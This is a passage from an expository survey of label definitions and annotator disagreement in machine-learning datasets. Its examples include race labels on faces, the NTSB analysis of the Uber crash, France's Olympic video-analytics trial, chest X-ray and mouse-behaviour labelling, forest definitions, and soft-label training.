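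Yang and colleagues labelled skin colour instead of race because skin colour is easier to see. Other researchers label faces by race to test whether a system works equally well for everyone. Khan and Fu (2021) asked in *One Label, One Billion Faces* whether "White" or "South Asian" means the same thing in different datasets.

One study trained the same kind of classifier on each of four face datasets with matching racial categories (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), so that each classifier would learn its own dataset's rules for assigning race. On average, every classifier did worse on the other three datasets than on its own, although two did slightly better on particular ones. The classifier trained on BFW, which has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people, scored 90.3% on its own dataset and averaged 72.2% on the others. The one trained on FairFace, which has about 72,000 different people,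 fell from 85.7% to 81.0%.

Khan and Fu then had all four classifiers label the same faces and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. The table therefore shows agreement among the four classifiers, and people might agree more or less than they do.

| Category | Average kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | 0.67 (FairFace) | 0.90 (RFW) |
| East Asian | 0.73 | 0.58 (FairFace) | 0.81 (BFW) |
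| South Asian | 0.65 | 0.60 (FairFace) | 0.73 (BFW) |
| White | 0.62 | 0.44 (FairFace) | 0.75 (LAOFIW) |

The classifiers could disagree because the annotators followed different rules, or because the datasets contained different sorts of face. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another slightly more than classifiers from different datasets, despite having much less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules conflict. The evidence is modest, as the average gain in kappa was between 0.02 and 0.07, and LAOFIW was an exception. Thirds of one dataset also share the same source of photographs, which would raise agreement even if all the annotators had followed the same rules.

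The last experiment used small sets of faces, between 27 and 49 each, from eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less about Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). They agreed far more about Gambians (0.89) than about Ethiopians (0.58). Khan and Fu suspect that the high figure for "Black" reflects a narrow idea of who counts as Black, shared by all four datasets. If so, the high kappa is a warning sign that the datasets share a stereotype.

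A developer who uses such data to check a system for fairness may close the performance gap between "White" and "South Asian" faces on one dataset and find it again on another, because the datasets use the same labels for different kinds of faces. The scheme also leaves out Indigenous Americans, and it is unclear where people from the Middle East or North Africa belong.

### Harms from tagging pictures

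Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, look at systems that attach words to photographs, for example to make them searchable or to describe them to blind people. They are concerned with representational harms, which affect how people see a social group, as opposed to decisions that deny somebody a job or a loan. They list four types:

- **Reifying** a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A classifier that sorts faces into men and women assumes that gender is visible and that there are only two.
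- **Stereotyping** happens when some systems tag female doctors as "nurse".
- **Demeaning** a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. Google Photos once applied the tag "gorillas" to a picture of Black people. Neither the tag nor the picture was a problem without the other.
- **Erasing** a group means failing to recognise its members or things bound up with their identity. A system might tag Christian objects but have no tag for a menorah.

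They add a fifth concern, that a system can deny people the chance to say for themselves who they are. They count this as a harm to individuals, though it can lead to any of the other four.

The remedies conflict, because deleting every tag for a social group avoids reifying the group but can erase it. Katzman and colleagues think the right balance depends on how the system is used. The makers of a photo-sharing site might remove a risky tag, while the makers of a tool for blind people might decide that leaving something out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong. The level of detail in tags can also cause harm, as in one of their examples, a system that names dishes from richer countries individually but tags dishes from poorer ones as "food". An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this problem, because every tag would be correct.

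Katzman and colleagues classify harms by type but do not estimate how often each occurs. They argue that no single measurement would be enough to do so, because different tests reveal different parts of the same harm.

### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A safety operator was sitting behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

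The software classified moving objects as vehicles, pedestrians or bicyclists, and labelled anything it could not identify "other". It used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and could predict the same for a bicycle. It treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned pedestrians no destination unless they were near a crossing, though it might still predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could measure their movement.

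The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. A single position does not show which way somebody is walking, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
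| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second, it was too late to avoid the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

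We estimate that a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have been just in time for the car to stop. The car was then travelling at about 45 miles per hour, roughly 48 metres from the point of impact, and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own limits on braking. At first detection, it was more than twice as far away.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, said that the software could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. The final report describes a narrower fault in how the software predicted the paths of people away from crossings.

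The list of labels included the right one, "pedestrian", but had none for a person with a bicycle. That gap may have contributed to the switching between labels, though NTSB did not say so. The rules attached to the labels did more damage than the list itself, especially the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told NTSB it estimated that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

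The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The labels explain why the software failed, but these other decisions left nothing to make up for that failure. We cannot tell from one crash how often the software switched labels on somebody without hurting them.

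### Eight events in French law

France has tried a label scheme set by government decree. A law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed software to analyse security-camera footage in real time at large events and alert the people watching the screens. It barred the software from using facial recognition or other biometric data. A decree that August limited the software to detecting eight kinds of event, which the government chose from an analysis of the risks to the Games.

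*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is an official committee's evaluation of the trial. The table gives the committee's verdicts, with examples of false alerts reported by the national railway company (SNCF) and the Paris police.

| Event | Verdict | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | 233 of 893 (SNCF) |
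| Moving in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | 0 of 21 (police) |
| Crowd too dense | Generally satisfactory | 42 of 401 (police) |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | 423 of 629 (SNCF) |
| Weapon | Uneven | Many; tested only in Cannes |
| Fire | Very poor | 3 of 7 (police) |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | No count |

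The three reliable categories depend mostly on where people are and which way they are moving. Two of the weak ones depend on something the camera may not show. An object is abandoned only if its owner has left, and the software could not tell the owner from anyone else standing nearby. A person lying down may have fallen or chosen to lie there. Flames are visible, but the software confused fires with car headlights, flashing lights and illuminated signs.

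Some alerts were correct but useless. During the Olympics, SNCF counted 102 true detections of abandoned objects, but 81 were cleaning equipment. Worse, the software sometimes flagged people sitting or standing still, especially homeless people, as abandoned objects.

The decree named the categories, but the operators partly defined them when they set up the software. Many set a high threshold for crowd density, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre, and the software found no dense crowds at the Cannes film festival. The Paris transport company RATP set the speed that counted as a sudden crowd movement so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics.

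Unlike the audits and the crash report, this evaluation includes counts, but mostly of false alarms. The committee explains that missed events are hard to count because somebody would have to watch all the footage. Very few alerts led to action. SNCF reported three interventions during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas. In Cannes, officers went to check only one detection, a blunt sword that somebody had won at a funfair.

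The trial's legal basis expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, had already said that uses outside the scope of the 2023 law would need another law. Supporters have since proposed such laws. One report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, discusses a new trial for the 2030 Winter Games, and another considers a bill that would let shops use such software with the safeguards of the 2023 law.

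### What EU law now forbids

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 restricts two kinds of label for people. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans the use of biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

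The Act's preamble makes a distinction similar to the one between visible and invisible labels. Software may detect an obvious expression such as a smile or a frown, provided nobody uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system that detects a sleepy driver is outside the ban. One reason the preamble gives for concern is the weak scientific basis for reading emotions, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. JAFFE illustrates the difficulty of reading emotions from faces, because its "angry" photographs show women imitating anger.

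Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, along with systems that infer other sensitive characteristics from biometric data. The resulting duties, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

The ban on sorting people does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Researchers may therefore still label face photographs by race to test a system for fairness, using the same categories on which Khan and Fu's classifiers disagreed.

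## Disagreement among specialists in medicine, animal research and mapping

Radiologists and animal researchers agree well about some categories and barely better than chance about others, even though they have years of training and often work from written definitions. In *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery*, Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues (2025) explain why an expert may be unable to classify something in a scientific image. The decisive feature may be too small to see in the image, or noise may hide it. The published definition may also not cover everything researchers observe, a problem that a sharper image would not fix.

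### Chest X-ray labels taken from written reports

Some chest X-ray datasets are very large because nobody had to label the images by hand. Hospital radiologists had already written reports on the X-rays for the doctors who requested them, and software used those reports to mark each finding on a fixed list as positive, negative or uncertain. Two of the most widely used datasets, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000), got their labels this way. The labels therefore depend on what the radiologist chose to write and how the software classified it. According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), researchers typically count a condition as absent if the report doesn't mention it.

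Some labelling errors come from the software that extracts labels from radiology reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 MIMIC-CXR images. One disagreed with the label on 58 of them, the other on 49. In most of the disputed cases, the original report supported the radiologist, so the software had probably misread it. This happened especially often when the radiologist found nothing wrong, because such reports are full of phrases like "no pneumothorax", which text-mining software handles badly. The sample was small and balanced across conditions, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset.

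Better software for extracting labels from radiology reports would not remove all disagreement, because a report can differ from what readers find in the image. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), expert radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 239 of them, the report counted as normal but the image readers had found something. In another 194, the report counted as abnormal but the image readers had found nothing. The report and the image reading disagreed about whether anything was wrong in 43% of studies. Some of these cases involved borderline findings, and others involved harmless shadows that can look like disease.

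Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured how far radiologists agree when they label chest X-rays and when they label the written reports on them. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and labelled the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. The researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises a clash between "positive" and "negative" more than a clash between either and "uncertain".

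The radiologists agreed closely about the reports, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings. Their agreement about the images ranged from 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, had the highest agreement between readers of the reports (0.94) and the lowest agreement between reports and images (about 0.22). Two people can agree on what a report says even when it doesn't match the image, so high agreement about the reports is not evidence that the labels are right.

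Radiologists disagree partly because some labels are more specific than others. "Lung opacity" means any area that looks denser than it should, and consolidation is one possible cause. The senior radiologist noted that doctors normally use the patient's history to choose between the broad term and the specific one. Without the history, one reader might choose "opacity" and another "consolidation". When the same radiologists labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR studies, agreement between labels from the section of the report that describes the image and labels from the section that interprets it was low, with an average kappa of only 0.31.

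Fytas and colleagues then tested a range of models against both sets of labels. They used the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For atelectasis, the model ranked first on the report labels came ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the best model on the image labels came thirteenth on the report labels. Rankings for pleural effusion hardly changed. Many of the models had similar AUCs, so small differences could move them several places. The same model came first on the average of the four findings with both sets of labels.

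Most of these models had learned from report labels, yet they scored slightly higher against the image labels (for lung opacity, an average AUC of 0.77 against 0.73 or 0.74). This is probably because a model, like the image readers, sees only the image. Fytas and colleagues do not consider either set of labels better in general. Image labels suit testing what a model can detect in an X-ray, and report labels suit testing whether it matches the interpretation that guided the patient's care.

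### One label for several conditions

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied labels that cover several visibly different subtypes. Even when every label is correct, a model can fail badly on one subtype while its average score stays high. They call this problem hidden stratification because the dataset does not record which subtype each case belongs to.

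The clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. A radiologist reviewing a model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case by whether a drain was visible. The table gives the model's AUC and the results for a second model, which sorted X-rays of limbs and joints into "normal" and "abnormal".

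| Label | All cases | Easier subtype | Harder subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.87 | 0.94 (with a chest drain) | 0.77 (without one) |
| Abnormal limb or joint | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (worn joints) |

The pneumothorax model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the condition, so it did best on patients whom doctors had already treated and worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. The three AUC figures are slightly inconsistent. If each comparison had used the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be about 0.91 (80% of 0.94 plus 20% of 0.77). The gap between the subtypes is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

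A radiologist who checked the labels found that 92% of fractures had been labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of cases of joint wear. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient, so the least important findings are labelled least accurately.

Subtypes can also be rare. A model for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1% of all fractures but only about 90% of the subtle ones. It missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures in the test, but these are the ones doctors would most want help with.

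Finding such gaps requires somebody to think of the subtype. Hospitals usually record age and sex, so developers can check a model's performance by both. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these checks miss failures caused by unrecorded image features. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that clinically important subgroups often don't match the information developers have. If a dataset recorded a patient's sex but not whether there is a drain, developers could compare performance by sex but would miss the more important failure, which depends on the drain.

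### When a mouse is attacking

Neuroscientists often study aggression by putting an unfamiliar mouse into another mouse's cage and filming for about ten minutes. Somebody then marks what the resident mouse is doing in each frame. For *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis* (2021), Segalin, Williams and colleagues had eight people from one laboratory at the California Institute of Technology mark the same ten videos. All eight had scored animal behaviour before, though one had worked with flies. They received written definitions of three behaviours: attack, mounting and close investigation, which mostly means sniffing.

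The definitions left much to judgement. An attack included biting, tussling and the moments in between when the intruder was running away with the resident close behind. A longer chase without further attacks did not count, but the definition set no maximum length. In a few videos, an annotator had used a separate label, "attempted attack", for a resident circling an intruder that had reared up to defend itself. The researchers merged this label into close investigation because the behaviour looked more like sniffing than fighting, but another laboratory could reasonably have merged it into attack.

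Two of the eight annotators marked some behaviours as lasting far longer than the others did, and the researchers excluded those two annotators from the main analysis. The other six still disagreed about when a behaviour began, when sniffing turned into an attack, and whether to count two attacks close together as one. They differed more over the number of attacks than over the total time spent attacking. If a mouse bites, pauses for a second and bites again, one annotator may record one attack and another two, although both would record almost the same number of seconds.

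These differences came partly from personal habit. At least ten months later, all eight annotators marked two of the videos again. For attacks, one annotator's two sets of marks agreed more closely than the marks of two different annotators about 91% of the time. The figure for close investigation was 86%, and mounting showed no clear difference. A person who marks attacks generously therefore tends to keep doing so, and more practice with the same definitions would not necessarily make the annotators agree more.

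The annotators in Segalin and colleagues' study shared an employer and a set of definitions. Annotators from different laboratories probably disagree more, but the study did not measure this. Segalin and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of the three behaviours. *From eye to AI* (2025), a review of research on rodent social behaviour, describes the same problem and adds that whether an interaction counts as play or aggression can depend on how intense it is and what came before.

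#### Training on one person's labels

Segalin and colleagues found that models trained on labels from several annotators were less accurate than models trained on a smaller set of labels from one person. They therefore trained MARS on almost seven hours of video labelled by one member of the laboratory. Judged against that person's labels, MARS did about as well as the other human annotators on attack and investigation and slightly worse on mounting.

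MARS was also tested against the pooled labels of six annotators, with a frame counted as an attack if at least three of them had marked it that way. MARS agreed better with the pooled labels than with those of the person who had trained it, especially on attacks. This can happen because pooling removes some of each person's mistakes.

In *The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset*, Sun, Wild and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could adapt from one annotator to another. They trained a model on one person's labels, then adapted it to each of five other people from the same laboratory, using an hour of video that person had labelled. The scores below account for both missed behaviour and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

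| Model | Original annotator | Five other annotators, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.793 | 0.754 |
| Best entry in a public competition | 0.864 | 0.809 |

The drop is modest, but these models had an hour to adapt to each new annotator, and the scores do not show how an unadapted model would have done. The comparison also used different videos and less training data for the five, so not all of the drop comes from differences between annotators. The winning entry learned a separate setting for each annotator. Two of the five had similar settings, and the other three differed from them. *Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* (2021) went further and trained and tested a separate model for each of nine experts.

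Laboratories can also share a trained model. *Keeping it simple*, a paper from the developers of SimBA, another program for labelling animal behaviour, recommends this as a way to standardise definitions, which papers often give in only a few words. Two laboratories that both used MARS would apply the same standard to every video, but that standard would still be one person's idea of an attack, and sharing the model would not improve it.

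### What counts as forest

Makers of land-cover maps classify each patch of a satellite image, and much of their disagreement comes from schemes that define the classes differently. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts land as forest if trees cover more than 10% of it and the trees and the area are large enough. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, whose scheme NASA has used for its global maps, requires more than 60%. A hillside with 40% tree cover could therefore be forest under the first scheme but not the second, even if both mapmakers measured it perfectly.

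| Land | Label in one scheme | Label in another |
|---|---|---|
| Hillside with 40% tree cover | Forest (FAO) | Woody savanna (International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme) |
| Oil palm plantation | Agriculture, not forest (FAO) | Tree cover, not cropland (the European Space Agency's WorldCover) |
| City park | Settlement (United Nations climate panel's guidelines) | Grassland or tree cover (WorldCover) |

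Some of these schemes classify land by what covers it and others by how people use it. The FAO counts a felled plot as forest if the owner is going to replant it, although a satellite image would show bare soil.

The definition of forest has a large effect on estimates of its total area. In *Conservation policy and the measurement of forests*, Sexton, Noojipady and colleagues (2016) cite satellite-based estimates of the world's forest that range from 32.1 to 41.4 million square kilometres. They then took a single map of tree cover and changed only the threshold for counting land as forest, from 10% to 30% cover, both of which United Nations climate rules allow. The area of forest changed by 19.3 million square kilometres, which is about 13% of the Earth's land and more than the range of the published estimates.

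Anyone who compares maps from different years has to check that they use the same labelling scheme, because a change of scheme can look like deforestation. The scheme also affects which losses appear. If loggers thin a forest from 70% tree cover to 40%, it no longer counts as forest under a scheme that requires 60% cover, but it still does under one that requires 10%. A map that stores the percentage of tree cover avoids this problem, since each user can apply their own threshold.

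### When one group's outlines are too generous

In segmentation, a model learns to mark every pixel that belongs to an object, such as a tumour or a cell, from outlines that annotators draw. Annotators can agree about what the object is and still disagree about where it ends. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if annotators draw more generous outlines for one group of images than for another.

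One study used microscope pictures of brain-cancer cells that already had two sets of outlines, one from annotators told to draw tightly and one from annotators told to draw loosely. The loose outlines were about 4% bigger. The researchers tinted some of the pictures and paired the tinted ones with loose outlines. The tint was unrelated to cell size, but a model could use it to predict how the annotator had drawn. When all the tinted pictures it was trained on had loose outlines, the model scored about 4 points lower (in intersection-over-union, measured against the tight outlines) on tinted pictures than on plain ones. There was no gap when it was trained only on tight outlines.

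They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, enlarging half of the women's outlines and leaving the men's alone. Measured against the original outlines, the model scored 97.1% on men and 93.4% on women. Shrinking half of the women's outlines instead lowered the scores further, to 97.0% on men and 86.4% on women.

Another version of the model received each person's group as an extra input during training, so the researchers could then choose which group's style it used for everybody. After training with half of the women's outlines shrunk, it scored 96.8% when set to the men's style and 88.5% when set to the women's. With unaltered outlines, the choice made almost no difference (97.1% and 97.0%). The model had therefore learned two ways of drawing outlines, and the difference between them came from the annotation.

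An ordinary test can miss this because the same kind of annotator usually draws the test outlines. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, the gap between men and women was 21 points measured against the original outlines but only about 3 against the altered ones. Correcting the model can even look like a failure when the test uses altered outlines. When only half of the outlines were wrong, the correction cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, but the gap measured against the altered outlines rose from 11.5 to 12.0.

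The researchers created these biases themselves, so the experiments do not show how common such biases are. Parikh and colleagues also examined photographs of skin lesions with annotators' own outlines. Their method flagged 13.9% of the outlined area as suspect on lighter skin and 27.2% on darker skin. This could mean that annotators draw less accurately on darker skin, but lesions may also be harder for the model to find there, and nobody has a correct set of outlines to compare against.

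### Definitions, outside tests and costs

The fields differ in who decides what a label means, and in whether anything other than another expert's opinion can check it.

| Field | Who sets the definitions | Possible outside test | What a wrong label can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Dataset makers write the list, and radiologists decide what to mention | A CT scan, or a biopsy for a suspected tumour | A missed or unnecessary treatment |
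| Mouse behaviour | Each laboratory | None for "attack" | A false conclusion about a gene, drug or brain region |
| Land cover | International bodies, governments and space agencies | A field visit | Wrong figures for deforestation or stored carbon |
| Outlines of lesions | Whoever instructs the annotators | A biopsy identifies the disease, but seldom the edge in a photograph | Treatment of too much or too little tissue |

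An outside test is most useful when people disagree about a fact. A biopsy can show that a lump is cancer, and a surveyor can count the trees on a hillside. But the surveyor cannot settle whether 40% tree cover makes a forest, because the answer depends on what the label is for. Radiologists' disagreements over "opacity" and "consolidation" fall between these two cases, since further tests could often identify the cause but the X-ray alone may not.

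Of the three fields, mouse researchers have the least to check their labels against. They use the behaviour labels to decide which brain cells matter, so brain recordings don't provide an independent check. Segalin and colleagues, for example, identified 28 cells whose activity changed when a mouse began mounting, but defining the start of mounting differently could have produced a different set. They also used MARS to compare mice with autism-linked mutations to ordinary mice. One group of mutants spent more time attacking, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.037, with eight mice in each group), so a stricter or looser definition of an attack might have changed the conclusion.

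Some errors within a field do more harm than others, and an average score hides that too. Missing a worn joint on an X-ray rarely harms the patient, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that serious diseases are generally rarer than mild ones. If so, the cases that matter most will often have the least effect on a model's overall score.

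## Ways of building label schemes and how well they work

Radiologists, mouse researchers and mapmakers mostly use definitions written by others, but the makers of a new dataset must decide who writes the categories, how many people label each item, and what to keep when they disagree. Researchers have measured the benefits of some of these choices, mostly in small experiments.

### Writing the list first or grouping free descriptions

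In *EPFL-Smart-Kitchen-30*, Bonnetto, Qi and colleagues (2025) wrote their list of labels before anyone labelled a video. They filmed 16 people cooking one of four dishes, such as risotto or pad thai, in a kitchen with nine fixed cameras. They chose 33 verbs and 79 nouns, which combine into 763 actions, and wrote a rule for each verb to distinguish it from the others. Annotators then watched 29.7 hours of cooking and marked when each action started and stopped. They could apply several labels at once, so when someone cut a tomato, the annotators also marked "carry knife" and sometimes "hold tomato".

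The alternative is to let people describe the videos freely and group their words afterwards, as the EPIC-KITCHENS team did with its narrators. Bonnetto and colleagues object that this can leave similar actions with different names, such as "pour" and "fill". Their objection is reasonable, because pouring water into a pan also fills it but pouring oil on a salad doesn't fill anything, so merging the two words would be wrong for some clips and separating them wrong for others. An annotator with a written rule decides clip by clip. However, Bonnetto and colleagues did not label the same videos both ways, so we don't know how much ambiguity their method removed.

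Writing the list first also has drawbacks. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues explain that a short list may miss something important, and adding a category late takes a lot of work because the training and checking of annotators already depend on the old list. A long list means more work on every image. They cite COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, for which workers spent about 22,000 hours finding which of 11 broad groups of objects each picture contained, before labelling its 80 categories. Many entries on a long list also turn out to be rare. Bonnetto and colleagues dropped every action with fewer than three examples from their tests, which left 581 of the 763 actions.

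The researchers' list of actions probably fitted the videos well because they had also chosen the recipes and supplied the pans. A team filming in strangers' kitchens could not predict the actions as well, and free description would reveal some that nobody had thought to list.

Researchers decide the groups under both methods. The narrators of EPIC-KITCHENS supplied the word "wok", but the researchers grouped it under "pan". A dataset with free descriptions can keep the original words, so another team can group them differently. If annotators must choose from a list that offers only "cut", the dataset doesn't record that one of them would have said "scrape".

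A designer can combine the methods by collecting free descriptions of a few hundred clips, grouping them, writing rules and then labelling the rest from the list. The rules will still need changes, as the ReImageNet team found during its relabelling. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues recommend a category such as "uncertain" for scientific images. Without one, annotators may pick between two plausible labels at random or follow their own bias, and those errors are hard to find later.

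### Training on everybody's answers

Soft labels keep the disagreement that a single label would discard. Take the carrot clip from the first section, which five people out of ten called "peel", three "cut" and two "remove". Training usually minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the target for label k and $p_k$ is the model's probability. As before, each score moves in proportion to the target minus the probability. Suppose the model currently gives "peel" 0.7, "cut" 0.2 and "remove" 0.1.

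| | Peel | Cut | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target with the majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push on the score | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Target with the soft label | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Push on the score | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Training on the majority label makes the model more certain, moving its probability for "peel" towards 1. Training on the soft label makes it less certain, until its probabilities match the annotators' vote shares. The model answers "peel" either way, so its accuracy on this clip doesn't change.

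What changes is calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities reflect the real uncertainty. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

which is 0 when the model's probabilities equal the shares and grows as they move apart. A model that gives the three verbs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.52, while one that gives them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 scores 0.02.

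Over many similar clips, a model trained on single labels from different narrators learns roughly the mixture of labels that people choose. Majority labels overrepresent "peel", because it is the majority choice for a larger share of clips than the share of people who choose it.

A cheaper method, label smoothing, needs only one label per item. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula

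$$q(i) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[i=k] + \frac{\epsilon}{C}$$

where k is the chosen label, C is the number of categories, and $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest. With four verbs and ε = 0.1, "peel" gets 0.925 and the others get 0.025 each. The model becomes less confident, but it learns that "wash" is as good an answer as "cut", which no annotator believes.

Collecting several labels per item can also correct mistakes in the original labels, so any gain in accuracy might come from the corrections and not from the shares. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected new labels for two sets of digit images, one of real handwriting and one of ambiguous digits generated by software. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure"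 for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers counted "unsure" as half a vote, so if someone answered "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7, the shares were 0.67 and 0.33.

They trained the same small models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table shows one model's results on the images where annotators disagreed, measured against the new labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy, handwritten | Accuracy, generated | Divergence, handwritten | Divergence, generated |
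|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 56.3% | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 60.7% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft | 76.6% | 65.1% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Soft labels raised accuracy by about 3 and 4 points over the new majority labels, and more than halved the divergence on the handwritten digits. This model's accuracy improved a little even on images where everybody had agreed. Its calibration improved a lot, but almost entirely on the ambiguous images. On handwritten digits where everybody had agreed, the divergence was about 0.18 whichever labels the model had learned from. Part of the calibration gain was to be expected, because the researchers built the test shares by the same rule as the training shares. Pavlovic and colleagues also warn that results from simple digits and small models may not carry over to natural photographs or medical images.

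Six annotators per image cost much less than the 51 or so used for CIFAR-10H, the best-known image dataset with soft labels, but whether six are enough depends on the use. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), which studied text, found that a few annotators are enough to match the overall shares, but that ranking items by how uncertain people are takes many. If 90% of people would choose the same label for an image, for example, six annotators will all choose it 53% of the time, and the image will then look as clear as one that everyone would label the same way.

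Crowd workers' vote shares seem to reflect real ambiguity fairly well. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, three experts per dataset estimated how likely sampled objects were to belong to a given class. Their estimates averaged about 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for wrong ones.

A soft label does not record why people disagreed. The 0.2 for "remove" is the same whether the two people who chose it had a valid point or were not paying attention. The shares must also add up to 1, so a model learns to treat "peel" and "remove" as alternatives, although both are true of the carrot. Wray and Damen avoided this second problem for kitchen videos by collecting the share of people who accepted each verb separately.

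### Answering at a coarser level

People who disagree about a detail often agree about something broader, and a hierarchy of labels lets them record that agreement. A model can also use a broader label by adding up the probabilities of the narrower ones. If it gives "peeling a carrot" 0.45, "peeling a parsnip" 0.40 and "cutting a carrot" 0.15, then "peeling" gets 0.85. A developer who wants at least 80% confidence can have the system answer "peeling".

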